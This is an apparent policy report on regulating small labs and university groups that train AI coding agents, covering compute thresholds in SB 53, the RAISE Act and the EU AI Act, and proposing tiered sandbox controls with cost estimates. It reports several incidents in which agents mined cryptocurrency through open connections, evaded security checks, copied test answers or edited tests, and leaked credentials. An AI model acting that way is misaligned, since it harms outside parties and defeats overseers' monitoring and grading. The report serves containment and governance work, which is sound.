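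University groups are far below the compute threshold. Sixteen GPUs, each doing $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second (a fair assumption for a high-end chip), would take about 500 years to reach it. A group that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model doesn't seem to become a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on the computing power the group itself uses or intends to use. The revenue test wouldn't exempt a small team inside a rich company. It would count all of Alibaba's revenue for the ROME team, so only the compute threshold keeps that team outside the law.

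A developer must report incidents from the time it starts training a frontier model, even before release, and the state's reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. But the definition of an incident is very narrow. Two of its four types require a death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which covers events with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

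This last type might cover the July attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports METR and Redwood's finding that the agents evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. ROME's mining probably wouldn't qualify even if the model had been large enough, because nobody was hurt and the team doesn't describe being deceived by the agent.

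Earlier versions of the bill were broader. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to win over opponents. They removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. The law now encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and this encouragement does not extend to labs that have never trained a frontier model.

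New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, uses the same two thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same definition of an incident, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. It also exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges, along with Empire AI, the state's shared computing project for researchers. SB 53 has no such exemption, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The difference hardly matters yet because no ordinary university group could cross the compute threshold, but it could matter if a consortium of universities trained a very large model together.

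In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that also focuses on frontier models and developers with revenue above $500 million. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but many of its main duties start in 2028.

These laws may change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that would override state AI laws for three years. California may also extend its own rules. In September, its governor ordered state agencies to recommend measures including wider incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) gives the deadline as 16 November.

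### The EU AI Act

The EU has lower thresholds but wider exemptions. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider has to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its provider has to assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents, even if the model is open-source.

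The best-funded open-weight developers could face these stricter duties without coming near California's threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters, for example, would reach $10^{25}$ operations after about 33 trillion tokens of training but would need 333 trillion to reach $10^{26}$.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a group that starts from a downloaded model becomes a provider only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

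Article 2 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has two research exemptions. One covers models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemptions are meant to respect the freedom of science, according to the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Together, they put most training runs outside the Act, whatever the agent does during them.

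The exemptions have limits that a research group could easily miss. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act was drafted without considering that academics often publish a model on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside the paper. Publishing may count as putting the model on the market. Apollo Research argues that internal deployment can also bring an agent under the Act, so using one for a lab's everyday work may be enough.

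The exemption for work before release also excludes "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as checking whether a system meets the Act's own requirements, which is rarely the purpose of an RL run. A lab could therefore probably train its agent on other people's live websites and still claim the exemption.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The Next Web points out that it applies only once a model is on the market, and that the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that was never put on the market. The Act does require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the $10^{25}$ threshold, which can happen before release, but that notice covers only the model's existence and not what it has done.

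Providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, sets deadlines for a first incident report, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also calls for companies to describe how they use a model to develop other models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) complain that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. A small lab has little reason to sign the safety chapter, since few of its models would fall under it.

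| Law | Compute threshold for incident reports | Research exemption | Deadline | Incidents during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Covered if they meet the narrow definition |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | $10^{26}$ | New York colleges and Empire AI | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Covered if they meet the narrow definition |
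| EU AI Act | Normally $10^{25}$ | Research-only models and most work before release | "Without undue delay", with fixed limits in the code | Generally not covered if the model was never released |

### China's rules

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba train their agents mainly under Chinese law. China's best-known rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. The rules therefore cover a company's public chatbot, but generally not the sandboxes where the company trains its next model.

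China's rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents may be more relevant. It took effect in November 2025 and has no compute threshold. Organisations that run networks in China must report incidents that cause enough damage, usually within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. The ROME incident may have caused too little damage to count, or may have happened before the rule took effect.

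### How far below the thresholds was ROME?

A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The model does roughly two operations per active parameter to process a token, and the trainer does about four more to work out the adjustments.

ROME has about 3 billion active parameters. *Let It Flow* identifies the base model only as "Qwen3-MoE", but the size matches Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Alibaba has said that it trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. For the base model, this gives

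$$6 \times (3\times10^9) \times (36\times10^{12}) \approx 6.5\times10^{23}$$

operations.

The ROME team then trained the model on about 500 billion tokens of code tasks and general text, followed by about 300 billion tokens of agent transcripts. For RL, the team selected about 2,000 tasks from 60,000 candidates. The number of RL episodes isn't public, so the next table uses one million, which is probably far too many. For the length of each episode, it uses the length at the end of the run by Du and colleagues.

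| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Share of $10^{25}$ | Share of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36 trillion | $6.5\times10^{23}$ | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| Further training on code and transcripts | 0.8 trillion | $1.4\times10^{22}$ | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| RL, on a generous assumption | 0.09 trillion | $1.6\times10^{21}$ | 0.016% | 0.0016% |
| Total | 36.9 trillion | $6.6\times10^{23}$ | 6.6% | 0.66% |

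The total excludes a round of fine-tuning on about a million examples, which would add very little, and the computing power used to generate the RL episodes, which would add about a third to the RL row. ROME therefore used about 1/15 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/150 of California's.

The figures for the base model are the least certain because the ROME paper doesn't state them, but they don't need to be exact for the conclusion to hold. A model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 556 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's threshold.

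The later training used about 2.5% as much computing power as training the base model. A university that downloaded the same base model and trained it in the same way would have stayed far below the EU's one-third criterion for becoming a provider. It would have had to train the model on about 12 trillion tokens to cross that threshold.

If one of ROME's more capable teacher models caused the incident, the calculation covers the wrong model. A teacher such as Claude could exceed the thresholds, but the duties would then fall on the company that developed it, not on the team that ran it in an inadequate sandbox.

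### Hacking and data-protection law

Laws against computer misuse apply to a doctoral student as much as to OpenAI, but the main offences generally depend on intent. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. In Britain, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. A student whose coding agent unexpectedly breaks into a server has probably committed neither offence.

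The student's legal position gets worse after the first alert, because someone who sees that an agent is attacking a stranger's server and lets the run continue can no longer claim not to have known. This gives groups a strong legal reason to stop the run quickly, but it may also make some less willing to check the logs.

The server's owner could also sue for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent. Giving the sandbox open network access and leaving a cloud password in it would be good evidence of carelessness. The university might have to pay for an employee's mistake, though doctoral students aren't always employees.

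Data-protection law is stricter in one respect, because an accident can trigger a duty to report. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that learns of a breach of personal data it is responsible for must tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If an agent finds a folder of student records in a researcher's home directory and uploads it somewhere, the university has to consider whether it must report the incident. The duty applies regardless of the model's size, and the AI Act's research exemptions don't affect the GDPR.

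The rules are harder to apply if the agent takes somebody else's data. The organization it was taken from normally has to assess and report the breach, but can't do so until it finds out. The lab may also become responsible for the copies in its transcripts.

### Clusters, clouds and funders

For most small groups, the rules enforced fastest are the terms of use for the machines they train on. The terms for university clusters typically ban cryptocurrency mining, attempts to access other people's files and any use unrelated to approved research. They usually hold the account owner responsible for everything done through the account. If an agent breaks these terms unexpectedly, the student running it may have a good defence in court, but the cluster's administrators can still suspend the account the same day.

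Cloud providers have similar terms and can act just as abruptly. They commonly forbid attacks on other systems and reserve the right to suspend a customer whose machines appear to be carrying them out. Many allow security tests on the customer's own machines but not on anyone else's. A group that trains an agent on hacking tasks should read the policy first and notify the provider if the policy requires it.

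These rules work well for punishing people after an incident but do little to prevent one. They usually don't require a particular kind of sandbox or a statement of whether anyone will watch the run. A cluster's administrators may not know that a job contains an agent, because from outside it can look much like any other program that uses GPUs.

Research funders could ask about agents before the work starts, and some already ask related questions. Applicants to the EU's Horizon Europe programme must complete an ethics self-assessment with a section on AI. American funding agencies often require data-management plans, and the US government expects universities with large federal research budgets to have research-security programmes. These conditions mostly concern personal data, discrimination, foreign interference or theft, so a professor can meet them all without saying what an agent may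 connect to on the internet.

Researchers in a neighbouring field have noticed a similar gap. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy for laboratories in which AI agents plan and run experiments, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) warn that existing policy doesn't address the potential for misuse when capable models can operate laboratories remotely. They made safety and governance a main part of the roadmap.

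### Why ethics boards usually miss these agents

Most research universities have a board that reviews studies involving people. The board usually starts by asking whether a study has human subjects, which is a narrower question than whether it puts strangers at risk.

The main American regulations define a human subject as a living person whom a researcher interacts with to obtain biological samples or information about them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. A professor training an agent to repair software doesn't plan to do any of this, so they can truthfully state on the form that the project has no human subjects, and the board may never see it. If the agent later disrupts a charity's website, the charity's staff still aren't subjects, because the professor wasn't studying them.

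The regulations also tell boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks. This keeps boards from blocking research because they dislike where it might lead, but it also gives them little reason to ask what people might do with a published model.

Review boards can miss even deliberate effects on outsiders. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel to see whether they would notice. The university's board had decided that this wasn't human-subjects research. The maintainers had spent time reviewing the patches and disagreed strongly, and in 2021 they stopped accepting contributions from the university for a while. A board that can miss a plan to deceive particular people is unlikely to catch an agent that might bother someone by accident.

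A different board might do better, but members trained in medicine or psychology aren't well placed to judge an allowlist. China's 2023 rules on ethics review cover AI research more directly and require a second review by experts for certain highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. An ordinary coding agent wouldn't obviously need that second review.

### Should small developers be exempt?

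The most obvious reason to exempt smaller labs and university groups is the work of compliance. The findings at the start of SB 53 include the aim of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A four-person academic project of typical length takes about 16 person-months, so one person-month of paperwork would use about 6% of the project's time, but a negligible share of OpenAI's staff time.

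Another good reason is to protect open science. If publishing a model brought heavy legal duties, some groups would stop publishing, and outsiders would lose a way to find problems. Zhang and colleagues could study harmful behaviour during training because they could download the models and train them further.

Small labs' agents are also mostly less capable, and regulators have limited time. How to sort incident reports, even those from the largest companies, is still an open question in California, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). If every university group had to report each blocked connection, officials might overlook an important report.

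These are strong arguments against giving a university group the same duties as OpenAI, but much weaker ones for using computing power alone to decide who has any duties at all. An accident depends heavily on what the agent can reach, which training compute doesn't measure. ROME was far below both thresholds, yet the containment in its training environment failed.

Compute is also becoming a worse measure of capability. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* mostly supports SB 53 but warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. If that continued, the computing power needed for a given level of capability after $t$ months would be

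$$C(t) = 10^{26} \times 2^{-t/16}.$$

In about four and a half years, a developer could then use $10^{25}$ operations to train a model that matches one trained with $10^{26}$ today. Charnock and colleagues add that giving a model more computing power when it runs can make it far more capable than its training compute suggests. Small models can also learn from a stronger model's transcripts, as ROME did, and the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards their total.

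California legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The EU already has more flexibility, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

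Compute has two advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can sometimes check the estimate. SB 53 requires the department to consider both when it reviews the definitions. By contrast, outsiders can't easily check whether a lab's sandboxes have open network access.

A compute threshold is a reasonable if imperfect test for expensive duties, such as publishing a full safety framework. It makes little sense as a test for whether a lab must tell a server's owner that an agent has broken in, which may take only an email. The GDPR's 72-hour rule for reporting data breaches already applies to small organisations as well as large ones, so a duty based on harm could work for a university. But a rule based only on harm would miss agents that nearly escaped. To include those, legislators would have to consider what an agent has access to, such as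 the open internet or a working password, as well as how much computing power was used to train it.

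## What would a workable minimum standard contain?

No law specifies how a five-person research group must confine an agent in training, so the group has to rely on voluntary guidance. Governments and companies published a lot of this guidance in 2026, mostly for organisations that test or use finished agents and have a security department. A small group could adopt something from nearly every document, but it would have to pick out the useful parts itself.

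### The existing candidates

The closest fit is the sandboxing protocol that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in August 2025, along with software for its Inspect framework. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model has and whether it can run code, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the agent can reach over the network. AISI wrote the protocol for people who test models, to help technical staff and the responsible managers agree on how much isolation a test needs. In a group of five, one doctoral student may fill both roles, but the three questions still take only minutes to answer and apply equally well to training.

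Keeping the axes separate helps because strength on one doesn't make up for weakness on another. In August 2026, AISI reported that its own agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to give them the same tools as a real attacker. A stronger barrier around the host machine wouldn't have helped. Correctly classifying network access isn't enough either, because a group can still allow too much of it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

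METR's *Isolation Levels* describes a simpler scheme that extends METR's standard and strict levels from network access to the host machine. At the strict level, a sandbox also has no special privileges and runs behind gVisor or in a microVM. If METR's software can't apply one of these controls, it doesn't start the run. Most tasks work at this level unchanged. The main exception is tasks that need a GPU. None of METR's hardened sandboxes can use one, so the GPU part of the task has to run in an ordinary container. This rarely affects coding agents, since the model runs outside the sandbox, but a group that trains agents to write GPU code would lose the extra isolation.

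The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is harder to apply because it comes from an industry body for frontier developers and covers agents in everyday use. Its best advice for a small group is to set fixed limits outside the model's reasoning, such as network rules, rather than rely on detecting malicious inputs. It also cites a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent is most likely to leak private data if it has access to the data, reads material from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. One proposed safeguard is never to allow all three together.

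A coding agent in training nearly always reads material written by strangers, because it works on public code. The group should therefore keep private data out of the sandbox and close the network. Avoiding the trifecta isn't enough, because that rule is meant to stop attackers from stealing data, and many training accidents involve no attacker. Kimi K3, for example, copied the answers to its test using only an open connection.

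The Forum also recommends asking a person to approve high-stakes actions, though it warns that people may grant the requests without reading them. An RL run would produce far too many requests for a person to review. If each of 20,000 episodes contains 50 commands, the agents issue a million commands in one run.

### What the American agencies recommend

NIST, the US standards institute, has several projects on agents. One is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which had deadlines in March and April 2026 for public comments and listening sessions, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI. Its title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order directs agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". A five-person group can leave both projects to its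 university's security office.

The most relevant document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. It explicitly covers training as well as testing. Its ten practices are voluntary and run from preparation to reporting (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

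The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but a small group could follow much of their advice at little expense. They recommend giving agents the least access they need, using each sandbox only once where possible, stating the limits of the task in the agent's instructions, and routing any network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report problems, which for a university group could be an email address that someone checks. Most groups of five would not have the resources for outside auditors or for tests in which other AI systems attack their defences.

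Their definition of an incident would be awkward for a small group to use. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and it treats actions caused by planted instructions as instructed. If instructions planted in a malicious file were the main cause of ROME's cryptocurrency mining, the mining wouldn't primarily count as a loss of control. A group that has just received an alert can't yet know what caused the agent's actions. A minimum standard should require the group to respond to what the agent did and determine the cause later.

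In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair, because although one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, victims depend on the organisation that caused the harm to do so.

Other governments have published similar advice. In May 2026, Australia's cybersecurity centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on adopting agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations in August to use sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls. In November, ASD's ACSC published *Securing AI testing environments*, which is more useful here because it deals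 with agents that run code or hold credentials during cybersecurity tests. ASD's ACSC's website lists small businesses among the document's audience, although the text mainly addresses senior leaders such as chief information security officers. A small group could easily adopt the document's advice to use short-lived credentials, test the emergency shutdown and not rely on prompts alone to control an agent.

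### The framework for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have had their own framework since November. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary precautions, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one.

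The framework covers whether and how to publish a model, not the sandbox the model trained in. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's parameters increases that risk. This is reasonable for release decisions, but it leaves out most of what has gone wrong in training.

The framework covers only models near the frontier and recommends lighter measures, such as simplified tests and self-governance, for releases well below it. A university's 30-billion-parameter agent would normally qualify for those lighter measures. Two of the framework's points still matter to the university. It recommends testing a model again after a material change to its training or tools, and it cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. A group that downloads a well-behaved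 model can't assume it will still behave well after RL.

### What academics have to declare

Rules specifically for academics cover much less. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. As of 2025, its questions covered the computing power used, ethics approval for studies of people, and safeguards for releasing models that others might misuse, but not what an agent could access during training. Funders' forms generally omit this too, and there seems to be no established standard for university groups that train agents.

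A conference could add one question: "What could the agent reach outside its sandbox, and how did you check?" The second half matters more because researchers can answer the first from memory but must have tested something to answer the second.

Checklists can become formalities, as studies of surgery suggest. In a trial at eight hospitals in different countries, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgeons adopted a safety checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, but a study of 101 of them found no significant fall in deaths, even though they reported using the checklists almost every time. The trial hospitals had volunteered and trained their staff, while many in Ontario may have filled in the checklists without doing the checks.

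Software can check many of the items in a standard for agents, which is an advantage over a standard for surgeons. METR's strict level is a checklist that software can verify, so nobody can pass it just by ticking boxes. A minimum standard should therefore require test output wherever possible and use written commitments only for things a test can't cover, such as who may stop the run.

### The model from biology

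Laboratories that handle microbes already have graded precautions. At biosafety level 1, students can work with harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench. Level 2 covers microbes such as *Salmonella* and adds restricted access and protective cabinets for work that could create a spray. Level 3, for diseases such as tuberculosis, requires controlled airflow, and level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, requires full-body suits or sealed cabinets. The level also depends on the procedure, so growing a large quantity of a microbe may call for a higher level than examining a small sample.

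The system adds little burden to low-risk work, and this is what small AI groups need most. A student who trains a model on programming puzzles shouldn't need the precautions that OpenAI needs for an agent that can break into a company's computers. Researchers, administrators and funders can also use the levels as a common shorthand.

But biologists usually know which microbe they have before they start, and its dangers are fairly stable. An RL run is supposed to make the agent more capable, so a group could start at one level and finish at another. Microbes also don't look for gaps in the precautions, whereas NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Distance doesn't protect against an agent with an open connection, which can damage a computer on another continent. Biologists keep dangerous cultures locked up after the experiment,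 while an open-weight group may publish the model for anyone to copy.

AI researchers do have one advantage, since a biologist tracing an infection can't replay it from a saved copy.

The institutions around the laboratory may be the hardest part to copy. A university that does this kind of biology typically has a safety officer and a committee that knows what the levels mean. It has neither for agents, so a research group would have to assign its own tier using questions it can answer without an expert.

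### A tier for a university's coding agent

A hypothetical group of five trains a 30-billion-parameter coding agent, about the same size as ROME, on one server with eight GPUs. The group could use a three-tier scheme like the one below, which combines AISI's axes for tools and network with a measure of capability. The thresholds are illustrative and not part of any published standard.

| Question | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
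|---|---|---|---|
| What can the most capable model in the sandbox do? | Rarely fixes a real software bug | Often fixes real bugs | Sometimes completes a simulated attack on a company network |
| What tools does it have? | None, or short programs that the grader runs | A command line and software packages | Hacking tools or real accounts |
| What can it reach? | Nothing | A fixed package mirror or a short read-only allowlist | The open internet, or any outside site it can change |

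The highest of the three answers sets the tier. Averaging them would let a group with an open internet connection qualify for a lower tier by using a weak model, and weak models have caused many problems.

The agent in the example has a command line, which puts it in Tier 2. A model about as good as ROME often fixes real bugs, which puts it in Tier 2 for capability too. Network access is also Tier 2 if the group supplies packages from a fixed mirror, but open internet access would move the project to Tier 3. Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack, so using it to produce training examples would also move the project to Tier 3, but only while it was working in the sandboxes.

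Tse and colleagues prefer a broader judgement that considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. These are sensible questions before a major release, but a doctoral student can't assess society's resilience before starting a training run.

Capability is hard to grade before training, and the starting model's score is a poor guide because training should raise it. The best published score for a trained model of similar size is a better forecast. The group can then test saved versions every few days and pause training if one reaches the next tier. A short test can still miss what a model does with more time or better tools. But a wrong grade is less dangerous because the tier also depends on tools and network access, which the group can check directly. A project that gives its model a command line gets the Tier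 2 controls even if the group underestimates the model's capability.

### What the controls would cost

Suppose the run lasts two weeks and has 20,000 episodes. Eight GPUs would use 2,688 GPU-hours, which would cost about $8,100 at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour. The hours and running costs in the next table are rough estimates that assume the group controls the server and the person doing the work has used containers before.

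| Control | Set-up (estimated hours) | Running cost (estimate) | Recorded incident | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account without personal files or keys | 3 | None | An OpenAI agent published a researcher's GitHub token | Stopped, if the agent had no other copy |
| No internet, and a fixed, read-only package mirror | 16 | Disk space | ROME's outside connection; Kimi K3 copying answers from GitHub | Stopped |
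| New gVisor or microVM sandbox for each episode, with limits on memory, disk and time | 16 | 2–5% more GPU time | A DeepSeek agent's text search crashed a kernel | Limited to one sandbox |
| Hidden solutions and tests, with grading in a clean sandbox | 8 | Very little | Agents in Huawei's LEGO-RL read solutions and edited tests | Mostly stopped |
| Script that checks the network and keys before each run | 4 | A few minutes | The open connection in the Kimi K3 test | Revealed before the start |
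| Logs labelled by episode and stored out of the agent's reach | 6 | About 7 GB | The ROME team had to match alerts to episodes by their timestamps | Explained sooner |
| Alarms that pause the run, tested before the start | 10 | About 96 GPU-hours per overnight pause | ROME's mining; OpenAI's failed shutdown in September | Revealed |
| Fixed rules for every transcript, and a model to read 400 of them | 10 | $36 and about three hours of a person's time | DeepSeek agents fetched finished code through package services | Probably revealed |
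| One page on who stops the run and whom to warn | 3 | None | OpenAI staff let a run continue after an alert in June | Possibly stopped |

The set-up takes 76 hours in total, or nearly two weeks of one person's work. For a project with five people working for four months, that is about 2.4% of their time. The real figure could easily be double. In a tutorial on using microVM sandboxes with a coding assistant, the University of Cambridge tells staff to expect to redo the set-up at least once. Later projects should take much less time, since the group can reuse most of the work.

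The GPU time estimate depends on how much the stronger sandbox slows the agent's commands. In Amazon's runs, commands took up 9–26% of a sandbox's lifetime. If the stronger sandbox made every command take 20% longer, each episode would take about 2–5% longer.

Some tasks would slow down much more. One of METR's microVM settings records each program before it starts. In a test on half a processor, a simple loop started about 410 programs a second without the recording and 35 with it. With 64 loops running at once, the recording made no difference. The group should time a few of its own tasks before choosing a sandbox.

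One overnight pause that leaves eight GPUs idle for 12 hours wastes 96 GPU-hours, or about $290. The slower sandboxes and the transcript checks bring the total to roughly $500–750, or 6–9% of the GPU bill.

A microVM or gVisor matters more for a small group than for a company with many servers, unless the group has a spare machine for the sandboxes. If everything runs on one server, a kernel crash stops the whole run, and an agent that takes over the kernel can alter its own score.

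The tests that decide the reward also need protection. METR recommends isolating a scoring service or hidden test set from the network so that the agent can't reach it. If everything runs on one server, the group could keep the tests in a folder that belongs to another account until grading.

These controls wouldn't stop everything. An agent could find a new flaw in gVisor, or learn a shortcut that neither the rules nor the reading model detects.

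### Can the poorest groups afford it?

The burden is heaviest for people with the least money. DeepSeek can spread the cost of a good sandbox over millions of episodes a day, but for a doctoral student working alone on a four-month project, 76 hours is about 12% of the working time.

A student short of time should start with four things: a separate account, no internet access, the script that checks both, and the page on how to stop the run. Closing the network takes perhaps two hours if the student installs the packages beforehand and doesn't need a mirror, so the four together take about 12 hours. They prevent most of the ways a coding agent could harm people outside the group. Much of the remaining work protects the group's own results and machine, so the group has its own reasons to do it.

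Tier 1 projects would need only these four. Tier 3 projects would need everything in the table, plus a separate machine for the sandboxes and a person ready to stop the run whenever it is active. A group of five could manage this by training only during working hours. A run that takes two weeks nonstop would then take more than eight, which is a good reason to avoid Tier 3 unless the research needs the open internet.

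### Who could enforce it

Conferences and journals could reach many academic groups quickly, but they act after the run has finished, and their record on disclosure isn't encouraging. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite analyses in which journals' rules on disclosing AI use did little to curb undisclosed AI-assisted writing. Sandboxes should be somewhat easier to check than AI-assisted writing, because many groups publish their code and a reviewer can look at the network settings. Even if nobody checked the answers, readers would learn more than they do when groups report nothing.

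Funders can act before the work starts, and they can pay for it. In biology, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long made its rules on genetic engineering a condition of funding. If an institution receives NIH money for this research, the rules cover all of its genetic engineering work, including privately funded projects. A similar rule for agents would cover a group with its own server, but not DeepSeek or most startups. Because grants last for years, their conditions should refer to a maintained standard rather than list particular tools.

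The companies and universities that supply computing power are in the best position to prevent an accident. They could give every new job a closed network by default and require researchers to request exceptions. This would protect even groups that had never heard of the standard. But a commercial cloud provider might worry about losing customers to a rival with fewer restrictions, and a group that owns its eight GPUs wouldn't be affected.

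Insurance is probably the weakest way to enforce a standard at universities. They often insure the whole institution, so one laboratory's sandbox is unlikely to change the premium. Insurers also lack the incident records they would need to price the risk. They may have more influence over startups, whose customers sometimes insist on cyber insurance. An insurer might refuse to pay a claim if a startup gave false answers about its sandboxes, which is a stronger penalty than any conference could impose.

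Cluster operators should probably adopt the standard first, because they can change a default without waiting for anyone to apply for a grant or submit a paper. Funders could then extend it to groups with their own machines and include the set-up time in the grant budget.

Somebody still has to check the answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that frontier labs give independent evaluators continuous access, similar to the on-site inspections that nuclear plants and banks already have. In the first trial, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. Three working weeks are about 120 hours, more than the whole set-up in the example takes, so inspecting every university group this way would make no sense. A funder could instead ask each group to submit the output of its network test, then choose a few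 groups at random and watch them run it again.

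## Which shared services could do the work for them?

If 50 university groups each spent 76 hours building much the same controls, they would use about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. Groups can already avoid some of that duplication, because a government institute gives away sandbox software and advice, and several companies rent out sandboxes. None of these services provides all the controls a group needs, and each leaves the group to decide what its agents may contact. A shared service can also expose all its users to the same mistake, as three frontier labs found in the summer of 2026.

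### Free software and a playbook

AISI's Inspect toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox. The Docker plugin runs containers on one machine and suits a first project. The Kubernetes plugin runs them across a cluster. The Proxmox plugin gives the agent a full virtual machine, and AISI recommends it for high-risk tests. In all three, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI uses the whole toolkit and has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt parts of it.

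The software is free, but the group needs machines and someone who understands them. AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* warns that the Kubernetes plugin follows the institute's own conventions and may need adapting even for a group that already has a cluster. Proxmox needs a server the group fully controls, which rules out most shared university machines.

The Podman plugin from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, may be the most promising one for a university cluster among those listed in AISI's *Inspect Extensions*. Podman can run ordinary container images without root access, though usually not on clusters that turn off user namespaces. A group that isn't sure whether a container is enough for its model could try SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI published in March to measure whether agents can break out of containers.

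Whichever plugin a group picks, it should still check the network settings, as the dispute over the Kimi K3 test showed.

In July 2026, the institute also released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems around Inspect. Its five parts are Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale, and AISI says a single researcher can adopt one without the rest. A group of five will probably find two parts most useful: Isolate, which covers matching containment to risk, and Connect, which covers auditing and paying for calls to outside models. Scale covers running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers, which few groups of that size will attempt.

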